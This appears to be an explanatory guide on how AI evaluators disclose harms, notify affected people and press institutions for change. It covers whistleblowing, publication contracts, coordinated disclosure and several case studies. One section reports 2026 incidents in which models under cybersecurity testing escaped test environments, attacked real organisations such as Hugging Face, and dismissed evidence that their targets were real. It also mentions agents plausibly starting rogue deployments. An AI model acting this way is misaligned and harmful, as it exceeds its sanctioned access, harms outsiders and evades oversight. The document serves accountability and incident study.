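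California's general whistleblower law protects employees "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", as quoted by Kodama and Chen. The main clause of SB 53 on catastrophic danger has no such wording. A safety researcher who reports a broken law is therefore more clearly protected than one who reports a danger that breaks no law, even if the danger is the more serious problem.

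Employers can reasonably worry that if every critical test report counted as whistleblowing, a lab might hesitate to dismiss an evaluator whose work was careless. The usual legal standard addresses much of this concern. The employee must show that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer can then win by proving that it would have dismissed them even without the report.

Until the law is clearer, a tester with a serious concern should raise it separately from the routine report. The hospital's team could send a short, dated message to a recipient named in the law. The message should identify the danger or suspected violation and state that the tester is reporting it as such. This may not settle the legal question, but it makes it harder for an employer to claim later that nobody raised a concern.

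Going to the press is riskier. Illinois's SB 315 amends the state's whistleblower law without specifying who must receive a disclosure, so METR thinks it may protect disclosures to the public. Ganz and Koch advise legislators against protecting public disclosure in US law because they consider such protection unprecedented there. But in an analysis of the federal bill that same month, they and their colleagues recommend protecting public disclosure when other channels have failed or serious danger is imminent. Several nonprofits help AI workers find a lawyer, sometimes free of charge, before they disclose anything outside their company.

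## How to tell affected people and the public

An authority may keep an incident report confidential, so the hospital could meet every legal deadline without any patient learning what had happened. The hospital and its evaluators still have to decide who else should know. The order should depend on how much each group could lose by waiting:

1. People in immediate danger
2. Whoever can stop the harm
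3. Other deployers that may have the same problem
4. The public

These steps are in order of priority, but nobody has to finish one before starting the next. Patients and other hospitals still need to hear about the gap even if the managers ignore the memo.

The hospital's tester has already phoned the duty doctor about the twelve uninsured patients with chest pain, and the team has written to the chief medical officer. Another 378 uninsured patients did not get the same-day appointment that the assistant recommended. The team can't tell which of them lost out because they were uninsured, but the hospital can write to all 378:

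> On 14 April you asked us for an appointment. Our triage software recommended that you see a clinician that day, but we did not give you a same-day appointment. If you still feel unwell, call the number above and a nurse will speak to you today. We have since found that uninsured patients got these appointments less often than insured patients. We do not yet know why. We will write again by 30 June to tell you what we have found.

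The hospital should send this letter, because an outside test firm usually has no right to use patients' addresses and cannot offer them care. The letter may bring complaints, which would be a fair result. It could also frighten uninsured people away, which would do real harm, so the offer of a call comes before the explanation.

The developer can send other hospitals the overall figures and ask each to make the same comparison. It should not tell them that the assistant is faulty, since the cause may lie in one clinic. If the developer refuses, publishing may be the evaluators' only way to reach those hospitals.

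### When the evaluators' own set-up caused the harm

In July 2026, three organisations discovered that models in their cybersecurity tests had reached real computer systems belonging to outsiders. In such tests, a model tries to break into a simulated network so that evaluators can learn how much it could help an attacker. The evaluators had chosen the network, its connections and its monitoring, so in these cases the surrounding system was their own.

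OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic told its models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the test environment, left a connection open. Those models entered the systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access to test models under the conditions a real attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, some of them directed at real people.

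| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins to review its own tests and stops all its cybersecurity tests the same day |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and tries to contact the three affected organisations, reaching two |
| 28 July | AISI's security team notices unusual data transfers, and AISI ends the test within about an hour |
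| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 4 August | AISI publishes its account, having first told GitHub, the software platform on which the models had acted |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish separate reports on the Hugging Face attack |
| September | Anthropic corrects its July account and adds a fourth incident |

Anthropic and AISI stopped their tests before telling anyone outside, which was right because they could end the danger themselves. AISI then worked with GitHub to remove what the models had left behind and notify the users the models had contacted. A platform can often reach people whom an evaluator cannot identify.

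The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, so they could not have protected themselves without the call. An evaluator's duty to tell affected people is strongest in such cases. Anthropic identified the incidents on a Friday and made contact on the Monday. Since the models had obtained login details, an incomplete warning on the Friday would have been better.

OpenAI found out too late to warn its victim, Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, at least a week passed before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Evaluators can't follow any plan for whom to tell first unless they monitor the test while it is running.

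OpenAI's public disclosure helped others with the same problem. It prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs, and the review uncovered incidents going back to April. Anthropic then urged other labs to look for similar incidents.

### Publishing quickly without guessing at the cause

Anthropic published its account within a week of finding the incidents and warned that the account might change. It wrote that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, so the incidents were closer to a failure of the test set-up than of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend.

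In September, Anthropic (2026) withdrew that explanation. Further tests suggested that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the targets were real and had been willing to risk harm to complete the task. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model had said. It had mistakenly blamed the surrounding system for a fault in the model, although the set-up was also at fault.

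Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, including those of a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

In its first account, AISI acknowledged that its design choices had partly enabled the models' behaviour, and wrote that it could not yet be certain when the models had understood that they were acting in the real world. By 23 October, it had published a further analysis of why one of the models behaved as it did.

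An early public account should state what happened, who may be affected, what they should do and when the next update will come. It should list the possible causes without choosing among them. Waiting until September for a reliable explanation would have left other labs unaware that they needed to check their own tests. But a confident early explanation can mislead those labs, because one that believes the fault was only in the set-up may close the connection and never examine the model.

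### Who investigates the evaluator

Evaluators who investigate their own set-up have an interest in the result. On 28 July, METR proposed that AI companies keep a systematic record of such incidents and that independent researchers lead or closely review the investigation of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, investigators would be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A full investigation might take months, so a narrower one could give the public the basic facts first.

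The Hugging Face case shows the value of outside investigation and how a contract can limit it. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and found that roughly 700 AI agents had taken part in the attack. Earlier accounts had suggested one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps.

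OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains. The investigators studied what the agents did over about a week, but not OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. This left out much of what an outsider would want to know about the surrounding system, such as why nobody stopped the test sooner. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), published the same day as the reports, pointed out that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

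Public authorities can ask about such things without a company's agreement. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI earlier that week, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate Anthropic's own incidents is broader. It initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the incident period, and lets employees share confidential information. But both parties must agree to any extension, so Anthropic could formally refuse one, though it has said METR can have as long as it needs.

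In response to the incidents, Anthropic also paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and resumed them after asking testers to commit to new practices. Under these practices, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), testers should block internet access by default, check that it is blocked before each test, tell the model what is out of bounds, and monitor it live. These precautions are sensible, but they give the lab another justification for ending a test. Contracts should therefore let a lab stop a test that has become dangerous, but not suppress the findings up to that point.

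### What to agree before the test

The contract should also settle the terms of publication, including who decides whether to publish, how long the client has to correct errors, what the client may remove, and what happens if the client withdraws.

The clearest recent example is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed the risk from AI agents the companies use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which non-public details it could include in a public report, and then wrote the public report on all four.

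The table compares the terms of that pilot with stricter ones that a firm testing the hospital's assistant might request.

| Question | METR's pilot | A stricter version for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to publish? | METR; the companies could not veto the report | The test firm, four months after it gives the hospital its findings, or sooner if patients are in danger |
| How long does the client have to correct errors? | One week with a draft | Two weeks, after which the firm lists the changes it made |
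| What may the client remove? | Any non-public information about itself | Only patients' details, security weaknesses and genuine trade secrets, with every removal marked |
| What if the client withdraws? | Until it approved the use of its non-public information, a company could leave without public notice | The firm may announce the withdrawal and publish any finding of serious harm |

Allowing time for corrections protects both the evaluator and the company, as long as readers can see what changed. When METR (2026) revised its review of part of an Anthropic risk report, it published both versions with a list of differences. Readers can then judge whether the company corrected a mistake or talked the evaluator out of a criticism.

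Redaction is harder to check, because readers can't see what is missing. An outside evaluator who has seen the redacted material can help. In its review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2025) judged that the redactions were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. In the 2026 pilot, METR noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies removed a number of supporting details without a note in the text. Marking every removal with a general reason, such as "security", would have shown readers how much was missing while revealing little about the removed material.

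Evaluators should keep some information out of a public report, whatever the client wants. ISED Canada recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. For example, a developer may need the exact prompts that defeat a safeguard, while the public needs to know that the safeguard failed and how serious that is. ISED Canada also asks evaluators to withhold test questions that developers could train on, and to declare conflicts of interest. There is no settled rule on what to share, and official evaluators left the question open at a meeting described by AISI.

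The hospital could publish the 88% and 61% figures. Reporting that twelve patients had chest pain might identify someone in a small town, so the hospital could write "fewer than 20" and give the exact number to the health department.

### What METR gained and gave up

Before the pilot, companies had required METR to get their approval for certain reports. In the pilot, four competing labs gave METR access to their most capable internal models and could not stop it from publishing. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made those deployments hard to shut down. It expected the danger to grow substantially within months.

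METR also wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Its largest weakness is that companies can leave silently, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to do so. Suppose ten hospitals join a study on the same terms, and the average gap between their insured and uninsured patients is 15 percentage points. If two hospitals with gaps of 40 points leave, the average among the other eight falls below 9 points, and readers can't tell why. The evaluator could prevent this by naming the participants at the start, or at least by publishing how many began and how many finished.

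The claims that METR held back are harder to judge. It left out some unflattering statements that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Any careful evaluator drops claims it can't defend, but METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies had affected its judgement, including how hard it resisted redactions. An evaluator that wants to keep working with a company may judge more claims indefensible than one without that interest would.

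This pressure comes mainly from evaluators' dependence on companies for access, rather than from money. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers as choosing when to engage outside assessors and how deeply. In a voluntary system, a lab can therefore punish a harsh report by not arranging the next assessment.

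METR made a reasonable trade for a first look at risks that outsiders could not otherwise examine. Because it also published the terms, readers know to take the dangers in the report seriously but not to assume there are no others. The same terms would be wrong for the hospital, where patients are already missing appointments. A right to leave silently would let the hospital end the test the week it learned of the gap.

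A larger number of independent evaluators would help, because a lab that punished one would still face scrutiny from the others. Laws that require outside audits, as Illinois will from 2028, would also help, because companies couldn't withdraw from them. Until then, evaluators could ask someone who doesn't depend on the company, such as a retired judge, to settle disputes over redactions.

### Coordinated disclosure for outside researchers

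Independent researchers have no contract in which to settle these terms, but they can use coordinated disclosure, a practice from software security. There, the vendor often gets about 90 days to fix a flaw before the researcher publishes. The delay keeps attackers from learning of the flaw before users have a fix, and it has a time limit so that the vendor can't ignore the problem.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed adapting this practice to general-purpose AI. It identified three obstacles: AI researchers have no habit of reporting flaws, few companies have a channel for receiving reports, and the law does not protect outsiders who look for flaws. It recommended a standard flaw report, disclosure programmes run by developers, and "safe harbours" for researchers.

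Suppose a researcher finds that the triage assistant rates chest pain as less urgent when a patient writes in poor English. A flaw report would include the product's version, the researcher's messages, the assistant's answers, and who might be harmed. The developer could then reproduce the problem and decide how urgent it is. The report should also state whether anyone has already been harmed, because actual harm would make the flaw an incident and require a faster response.

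If the triage assistant's fault comes from a general-purpose model, other medical products built on that model may share it, and competing models may have learned the same pattern. A researcher who told only the assistant's maker would leave patients elsewhere exposed. Longpre and colleagues want disclosure programmes to coordinate the response to such "universally transferable" flaws.

A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts if they test in good faith and follow published rules. These rules might require researchers to use their own accounts, avoid other people's data and report a serious flaw before publishing it. Without such a promise, the researchers most willing to criticise a company may have the most to fear from testing its products. The alternative is that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Rumman Chowdhury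 of Humane Intelligence put it in a keynote described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

Developers can reasonably worry that someone who wants to misuse a model will claim to be a researcher. Protection should therefore depend on what people do, not on whether they have a university post. Researchers also face a risk, because the company writes the rules. If it can forbid publication until it has fixed the flaw, it can keep the flaw secret by never fixing it. The rules need a date after which the researcher may publish even if the flaw remains unfixed.

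A developer's promise also binds only the developer. It would not protect a researcher if a hospital objected to having its nurses studied, or from prosecution under a computer crime law.

### When there is no fix to ship

Coordinated disclosure is poorly suited to harms that come from an institution's practices. Suppose a researcher studies a welfare office whose model recommends which applicants to investigate. The model treats Dutch and foreign surnames alike, but among the applicants it clears, caseworkers investigate far more people with foreign surnames than with Dutch ones. The software company has nothing to fix. The office could retrain its staff, change its rules or hide names from caseworkers, but this may take a year or more, and the office may deny that anything is wrong.

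The usual reason for secrecy, that publishing a software flaw early can help attackers, is also weak here, because nobody can use news of caseworkers' bias to break into a system. Secrecy mostly hurts applicants, who could challenge an investigation or find a lawyer if they knew about the pattern. The same is true of a police force that stops more people in one neighbourhood than its software recommends.

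Delays can also drag on, as happened with Amsterdam's promised report on human bias. When a finding concerns an institution's practice, the researcher should therefore wait long enough for the office to check the facts and protect people, but not for it to finish reforming. Two or three weeks will often be enough for the office to look for errors in the data, suspend any harmful action it can stop immediately, and write a reply, which the researcher can publish with the finding. The office can have much longer to change its practice, but it should make those changes in public.

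There are exceptions. Revealing exactly which answers trigger a fraud check could help people cheat, and revealing details of a police operation could endanger someone. The researcher can leave these details out and give them to an ombudsman or inspector. An office might also need another week to open a helpline for frightened applicants. It should give that reason when it asks for the week, because a general request for more time has no natural end.

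Researchers should tell an oversight body at the same time as they tell the office. Welfare offices and police forces rarely have a team that receives such reports, and the manager who opens the letter may be responsible for the practice. Unlike a software company, a police force can also investigate the person who makes the report. Researchers should therefore get legal advice and give copies of their evidence to a lawyer before they make contact.

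### Whether naming a company works

Evaluators can publish a problem without naming the companies responsible. The best-known evidence for naming them comes from the *Gender Shades* audit of face-analysis systems, which named IBM, Microsoft and Megvii (the maker of Face++) in 2018. All three released new versions within seven months.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested those versions on the same set of faces, along with products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The named companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates by between 5.7 and 8.3 points. The companies that the first audit had not named did much worse:

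| Company not named in the first audit | Overall error rate | Error rate for darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.66% | 31.37% |
| Kairos | 6.60% | 22.50% |

Amazon and Kairos could have read the 2018 audit and tested their own products for the same fault, but their error rates were still high. This suggests that companies are more likely to fix a problem when an audit names them than when they only learn that it exists in their industry.

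The comparison is not an experiment, though. The first audit did not include Amazon or Kairos, so Raji and Buolamwini could not tell how much those companies had improved since then. The named companies may already have been preparing new versions. They also knew which faces the auditors had used, so they could have improved on that test more than in everyday use. With only three named companies and two others, one unusual company could change the result.

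Even so, the size and speed of the improvement are good reasons to name a company when the evidence is solid and the company has had time to check it. METR gave up some of the pressure that naming puts on companies when it avoided comparing labs.

This evidence is less informative about naming a hospital, a welfare office or a police force. IBM and Microsoft could retrain their products, and their customers could buy from someone else. Uninsured patients may have no other hospital to go to, and nobody can choose a different police force. Naming such an institution can still alert its funders, courts and voters, who may be able to make it change. The evaluator should name the institution but not individual nurses or caseworkers, who may be following its rules and could face harassment for a pattern that no single worker created.

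## How to press for change in the institution that causes the harm

Publishing a finding does not oblige anyone to act on it. An evaluator who wants an institution to change its practice has five main routes, listed from least to most demanding.

| Route | Evidence it needs | What it costs the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend a change to the deployer | Which practice causes the harm, and ideally a small trial of the remedy | A few days' work |
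| Refuse to approve the system until the deployer makes the change | That the system makes the harm worse, or that approval would mislead people | The fee, and perhaps the client |
| Take the evidence to a regulator or rule-maker | A broken rule, or the same pattern in several places | Months of work, and possibly a dispute over confidentiality |
| Support the people affected | Findings that would survive questioning in court | Time, legal risk and some appearance of independence |
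| Argue that the practice should end | Repairs that failed or cannot work, and a comparison with what would replace the practice | Access to institutions that use the practice |

A recommendation should name the practice, the change, the person who can make it and the figure that would show whether it worked. In the invented trial in four clinics, extra slots and retraining made a large difference only when combined, so the test team could ask the chief medical officer to introduce both in every clinic by September and publish each month how many uninsured patients get the same-day appointments recommended for them. If the team asked the hospital to "address disparities in access", nobody could check whether it had complied.

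Refusing approval works only if the deployer needs that approval, for example because a funder requires an audit. The evaluator should state in writing what would change the decision. Refusal protects uninsured patients if the assistant serves them worse than the nurses did alone. If the assistant serves them better, they lose appointments when the evaluator refuses approval to put pressure on the hospital, and approval with conditions would be better.

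A regulator enforces existing rules, so it needs evidence that someone broke one. When the harm is lawful, the evaluator needs a body that can change the rules, such as a legislature, an accreditor or a professional society. That body will want to know how common the practice is, because a problem at one hospital rarely justifies a rule for all of them.

Evaluators can support affected people by explaining the results to them, helping their lawyer or testifying as an expert. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) describes an Idaho case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, in which the ACLU won an injunction against an algorithm's cuts to assistance for people with developmental disabilities. An evaluator who helps with such a case should expect the other side's lawyers to question every choice in the analysis and perhaps demand the working notes.

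Evaluators need the broadest evidence when they argue that a practice should end, because people will do something else in its place. Three cases show how much the results of these efforts can vary, though none began with a test of an AI model.

### How kidney patients got their waiting time back

Laboratories use the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. In 1999, researchers adjusted a common US formula so that it gave higher results for Black patients. They relied on small studies and a false theory about racial differences in creatinine, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test helps Black* (2026). *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI estimated glomerular filtration* reports that the adjustment raised Black patients' reported kidney function by 21.2%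 in one widely used formula and 15.9% in another.

The adjustment mattered because patients with advanced kidney disease can begin to build up waiting time for a transplant once their estimated function falls below 20, in the standard units. A Black patient whose unadjusted result was 18 would have had a reported result of about 21 or 22, depending on which of the two formulas was used, and could not yet start building up time. The unadjusted result first had to fall to about 17.3 under one formula or 16.5 under the other.

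Clinicians and community groups campaigned against the race adjustment in kidney function estimates, as *Promoting Anti-Racism in Clinical Practice* describes. The American Society of Nephrology and the National Kidney Foundation then set up a task force. Between September 2020 and June 2021, it compared 26 ways of estimating kidney function and heard from patients, clinicians, trainees and community members, according to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*. It recommended a formula without race, which gave laboratories a replacement.

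The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplant hospitals, made the change binding by barring the race-based formulas for OPTN purposes from 27 July 2022, as Poff (2025) explains in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out that this rule did nothing for Black patients who had already joined the list late. A further rule gave hospitals a year from 5 January 2023 to review their whole lists, look for old test results that would have qualified a Black patient sooner, and apply to have the lost time credited.

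The Inquirer reports that more than 21,000 Black candidates received credit, with a median gain of 1.7 years. The average wait for a kidney is three to five years. Black patients' transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings just after the change and then levelled off, while the rate for other patients did not change significantly. By June 2025, 7,484 of the patients with credit had received a kidney, but many of them would have received one anyway, so that number does not measure the policy's effect.

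Fewer than a third of Black candidates received any credit. Some had not known they had kidney disease until their kidneys failed, so there was no earlier result to find. Others may have had results that their hospital lacked the staff to track down. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation and Access to Kidney Transplantation* reports that 109 of 274 eligible Black patients at one centre received credit. The laboratory records of 104 were unavailable, and nine patients had died. Since 10 September 2025, OPTN's tightened rule has required hospitals to record which sources they search and tell each candidate the outcome.

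Williams (2023) criticizes the new formula in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, arguing that the old formulas led to the same treatment for Black and other patients with the same directly measured kidney function. He cites a projection that 5.51 million white and other non-Black adults would lose a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease under the new formula. The transplant figures do not resolve this concern, because they cover people who are already very ill. Anyone who proposes a new formula should check both who will benefit and who will go undiagnosed.

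The repair is also incomplete. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations were still urging the country to use race-free estimates in decisions about medicines. ConsultantLive reports that the gains have stalled because many Black patients never reach the transplant list.

### Why pulse oximeters are taking longer

A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. In a December 2020 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with laboratory tests of arterial blood. At the University of Michigan's hospital, when the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, a range that usually reassures a doctor, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of readings for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients. In data from 178 other hospitals, the shares were 17.0% and 6.2%. Any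 triage model that uses oximeter readings will inherit this error, however well it performs on the recorded data.

Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* notes that the problem was first reported nearly 40 years ago. In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommended that manufacturers test oximeters on people with different skin tones. Few appear to have done so. A study described by Sleep Review found that only 25% of the FDA's public summaries of oximeters cleared since 2016 contain any term relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. A manufacturer could have run such tests without mentioning them in the summary, but doctors would have had no way to know.

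The FDA has since moved slowly:

| Date | What the FDA did |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Warned that skin pigmentation can affect accuracy |
| November 2022 and February 2024 | Held expert panels, which found worse performance in patients with dark skin |
| January 2025 | Published draft guidance with stricter tests and new labels |
| October 2026 | Listed the final guidance as a second-tier priority for the next 12 months |

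Taylor (2026) explains in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA publishes documents outside its top tier only if resources permit. The FDA's draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), consists of "non-binding recommendations" and is marked as not for implementation. Almost six years after the finding, manufacturers still have no final version to follow, and a final version would not be binding either.

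Some manufacturers have already acted. In July 2026, the FDA cleared a Philips sensor that the company describes as accurate across skin tones (Pennic, 2026, *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*). The FDA says it will generally decide within 30 days when a manufacturer shows that an existing device already works equally well across skin tones and needs only a new label. But hospitals still own many older devices, and replacing them costs much more than changing a formula in a laboratory's software.

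Compensating patients harmed by wrong oximeter readings is also harder. A laboratory's old kidney results show who should have joined the transplant list earlier. But when a doctor sent a patient home after a reassuring oximeter reading, there was usually no blood test to show that the reading was wrong, so those patients can't now be identified.

An evaluator who finds this problem in a triage model should take it to the hospital without waiting for the FDA. The hospital can tell staff to order a blood test when a patient's symptoms look worse than the pulse oximeter reading suggests, and can start tracking how the two results compare by skin tone. That would protect some patients immediately and give the FDA better evidence.

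### What remained after Chicago's police risk scores

Starting in 2012, Chicago's police department developed a model that scored people on their risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or attacker. It eventually covered nearly 400,000 people. In 2016, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood of the RAND Corporation published an evaluation of an early version, which the police used in 2013 to list 426 people. Being on the list did not make people less likely to be shot, but it made them more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The police had presented the list as a way to offer help as well as warnings, but they seemed to be using it partly to find suspects.

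The department shut the programme down on 1 November 2019. Chicago's inspector general, who investigates the city's own agencies, reported in January 2020 that the scores were unreliable, officers were poorly trained in their use and the controls on access were too weak. The inspector general also objected that the model counted arrests that never led to a conviction. Someone whom officers had arrested without good reason could therefore receive a higher score and then more police attention, which created further chances of arrest.

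The inspector general advised the department to consider these problems before it built anything similar. But the police went on making arrests and keeping the same kind of records after the model was gone. Chicago's police reported roughly 600,000 traffic stops in 2019 and more than 500,000 in both 2022 and 2023. About half of the drivers stopped were Black, though fewer than a third of the city's residents are.

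These figures do not show what effect ending the model had. Traffic stops had been rising for years for other reasons, and the pandemic reduced them for a time. A court-supervised reform agreement also took effect in 2019, so a change in policing might have had nothing to do with the model. No public study seems to have tracked whether officers treated people with high scores differently after the model ended. There also appears to have been no scheme to find people the police had pursued because of their scores.

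Chicago's inspector general criticised the police department's gang database in 2019, and the department planned to replace it with a new one. In September 2023, a recently created civilian commission with power over police policy voted to prohibit such databases. The commission could block both the original and its replacement, which the inspector general could not do.

### What separated repair from withdrawal

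| | Kidney formulas | Pulse oximeters | Chicago's risk scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a body with authority order a change? | Yes, OPTN did so for every transplant hospital | No, the FDA has authority over devices but has so far offered only advice | No, the police ended the programme themselves, and the inspector general could only advise |
| Was there an agreed replacement? | Yes, a formula without race | Partly, some newer devices and a draft standard for testing them | No |
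| Could anyone compensate those harmed? | Yes, with waiting time, where records survived | Hardly, because few records show who was harmed | Nobody appears to have tried |

Authority mattered most in the kidney case, although it would have achieved little without the task force's formula. The FDA's experience shows that authority is not enough if the body that has it only gives advice. In Chicago, nobody had agreed on what the police should do instead of using the model, so the police could drop it and change little else.

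Three cases are too few to establish a general rule, and these differ in other ways. Changing a formula takes little work, while changing how a police force chooses whom to stop involves thousands of officers and a long political dispute. The kidney task force also had a single number to correct. It would still help an evaluator to write down, before choosing a route, who can order the change, what would replace the practice and whose records would show the harm.

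The hospital's board can order the change, replacing the current arrangement with reserved appointment slots and retraining. The triage log identifies the uninsured patients who missed a recommended appointment, so the hospital could offer each of them a prompt one. It should keep the log until it has made these offers, even if it withdraws the assistant.

### How often AI audits change anything

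Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic studies related to AI auditing, published between 2018 and 2022, and examined the work of journalists, campaign groups, law firms, consultants and government bodies. They concluded that only some audits lead to accountability, such as a redesigned product, a new rule or a ban. Academic audits did worst because researchers rarely called for concrete changes when they presented their findings. Among studies that tested a product, model or algorithm, 14% used the word "accountability" in their abstracts, compared with 33% of studies that examined the wider setting.

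These percentages describe what researchers wrote about. Birhane and colleagues did not calculate how often audits succeeded, because the effects of academic work were often unclear. They also chose prominent organisations outside universities, so their examples probably make journalism and campaigning look more successful than they usually are.

In the successful cases, the auditors named a specific target, asked for a specific response, worked with the people affected and planned how to use the results. Whether the audit took place before or after launch mattered less. Foxglove, a British legal campaign group, took legal action on behalf of people harmed by algorithms. It helped reverse one that graded school-leavers in 2020 and end another that sorted visa applications.

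HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, shows what can happen when the client controls the audit. It commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and set the scope itself. HireVue later stopped using facial analysis, but only after a privacy group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. Critics said the company had misrepresented the audit and that the report was too general to support any particular demand.

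An evaluator can look beyond the model and still follow this advice to be specific, by investigating widely and then asking for specific changes. The hospital's team might study nurses, slots, records and insurance rules, but ask the board only for the two measures that worked in the trial.

Newer evidence suggests that requiring audits by law does not solve the problem by itself. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. The law lets employers judge whether their own tools are covered, so the other 373 may not all have broken it, but job applicants and other outsiders can't tell which ones did.

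### The case for ending risk profiling

Amnesty International argues that governments should stop using risk profiling in policing, welfare and migration. It defines risk profiling as estimating how likely a person or group is to break a law or rule, so its proposed ban would cover simple checklists as well as AI. Amnesty's *Automating Suspicion* draws on 133 academic publications and the organization's earlier investigations.

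The argument begins with the point that arrests and mistaken benefit claims are poor labels for crime and fraud, because both depend on whom officials chose to examine. A model trained on such records will send officials back to the same groups, where they will find more violations because they look harder, and those findings will train the next model. Amnesty also objects that profiling treats people as suspects because they resemble others. It argues that a human reviewer can't fix this, because the person has already been singled out by the time the reviewer sees the file.

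Amnesty wants agencies to investigate fraud only on concrete evidence about the individual. It recommends simpler rules, so that fewer people make mistakes, and suggests random selection as an alternative to profiling. In 2026, a Dutch national committee on racism and discrimination also called for fair alternatives such as random checks. Institutions do not always follow such advice. In 2025, the Dutch police's scientific advisory board told the force to stop making predictions about individuals, but police managers rejected the recommendation.

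Defenders of profiling can reply that an agency that gives up its model may return to its staff's hunches. Those may be no fairer, as Amsterdam found with its caseworkers, and they are harder to inspect. An evaluator can run the same 10,000 cases through a model twice, changing one detail between runs, but nobody can do that with a caseworker, who may not know why one applicant seemed suspicious and another did not.

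This reply is a good argument against returning to unguided discretion, but Amnesty is not proposing that. Random selection removes the hunches as well as the model, but it finds fewer incorrect or fraudulent claims. In one set of Dutch checks on student grants, 28% to 39% of the cases chosen with a risk profile involved such claims, compared with 3.6% to 3.8% of those chosen at random.

Amnesty answers that even the better figure means more than 60% of the profiled students had done nothing wrong. It adds that when fraud is rare, almost any targeted selection will beat a random one, but selecting students by a trait unrelated to fraud, such as shoe size, would find no more fraud than chance. A rate eight to ten times higher suggests that the profile used traits linked to fraud, unless investigators searched harder when they already suspected a student. The profile could still be unfair,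 because the average doesn't show which students faced the needless checks.

In an invented example, 20% of students belong to a minority, and 80% of the profile's needless checks fall on them. The table uses hit rates of 33% for the profile and 3.7% for random selection.

| Method | Incorrect claims found | Needless checks | Needless checks on minority students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile, 300 checks | 100 | 200 | 160 |
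| Random, 300 checks | 11 | 289 | 58 |
| Random, 2,700 checks | 100 | 2,600 | 520 |

With the same number of checks, random selection spares about 100 minority students but finds far fewer errors. If the agency wants to find as many errors as before, it must check nine times as many people. No group will be singled out, but more minority students than before will face a needless check. Random selection therefore protects people only if the agency accepts finding fewer errors or makes each check much less intrusive. A letter asking for a copy of a rental contract is easier to justify than an unannounced home visit.

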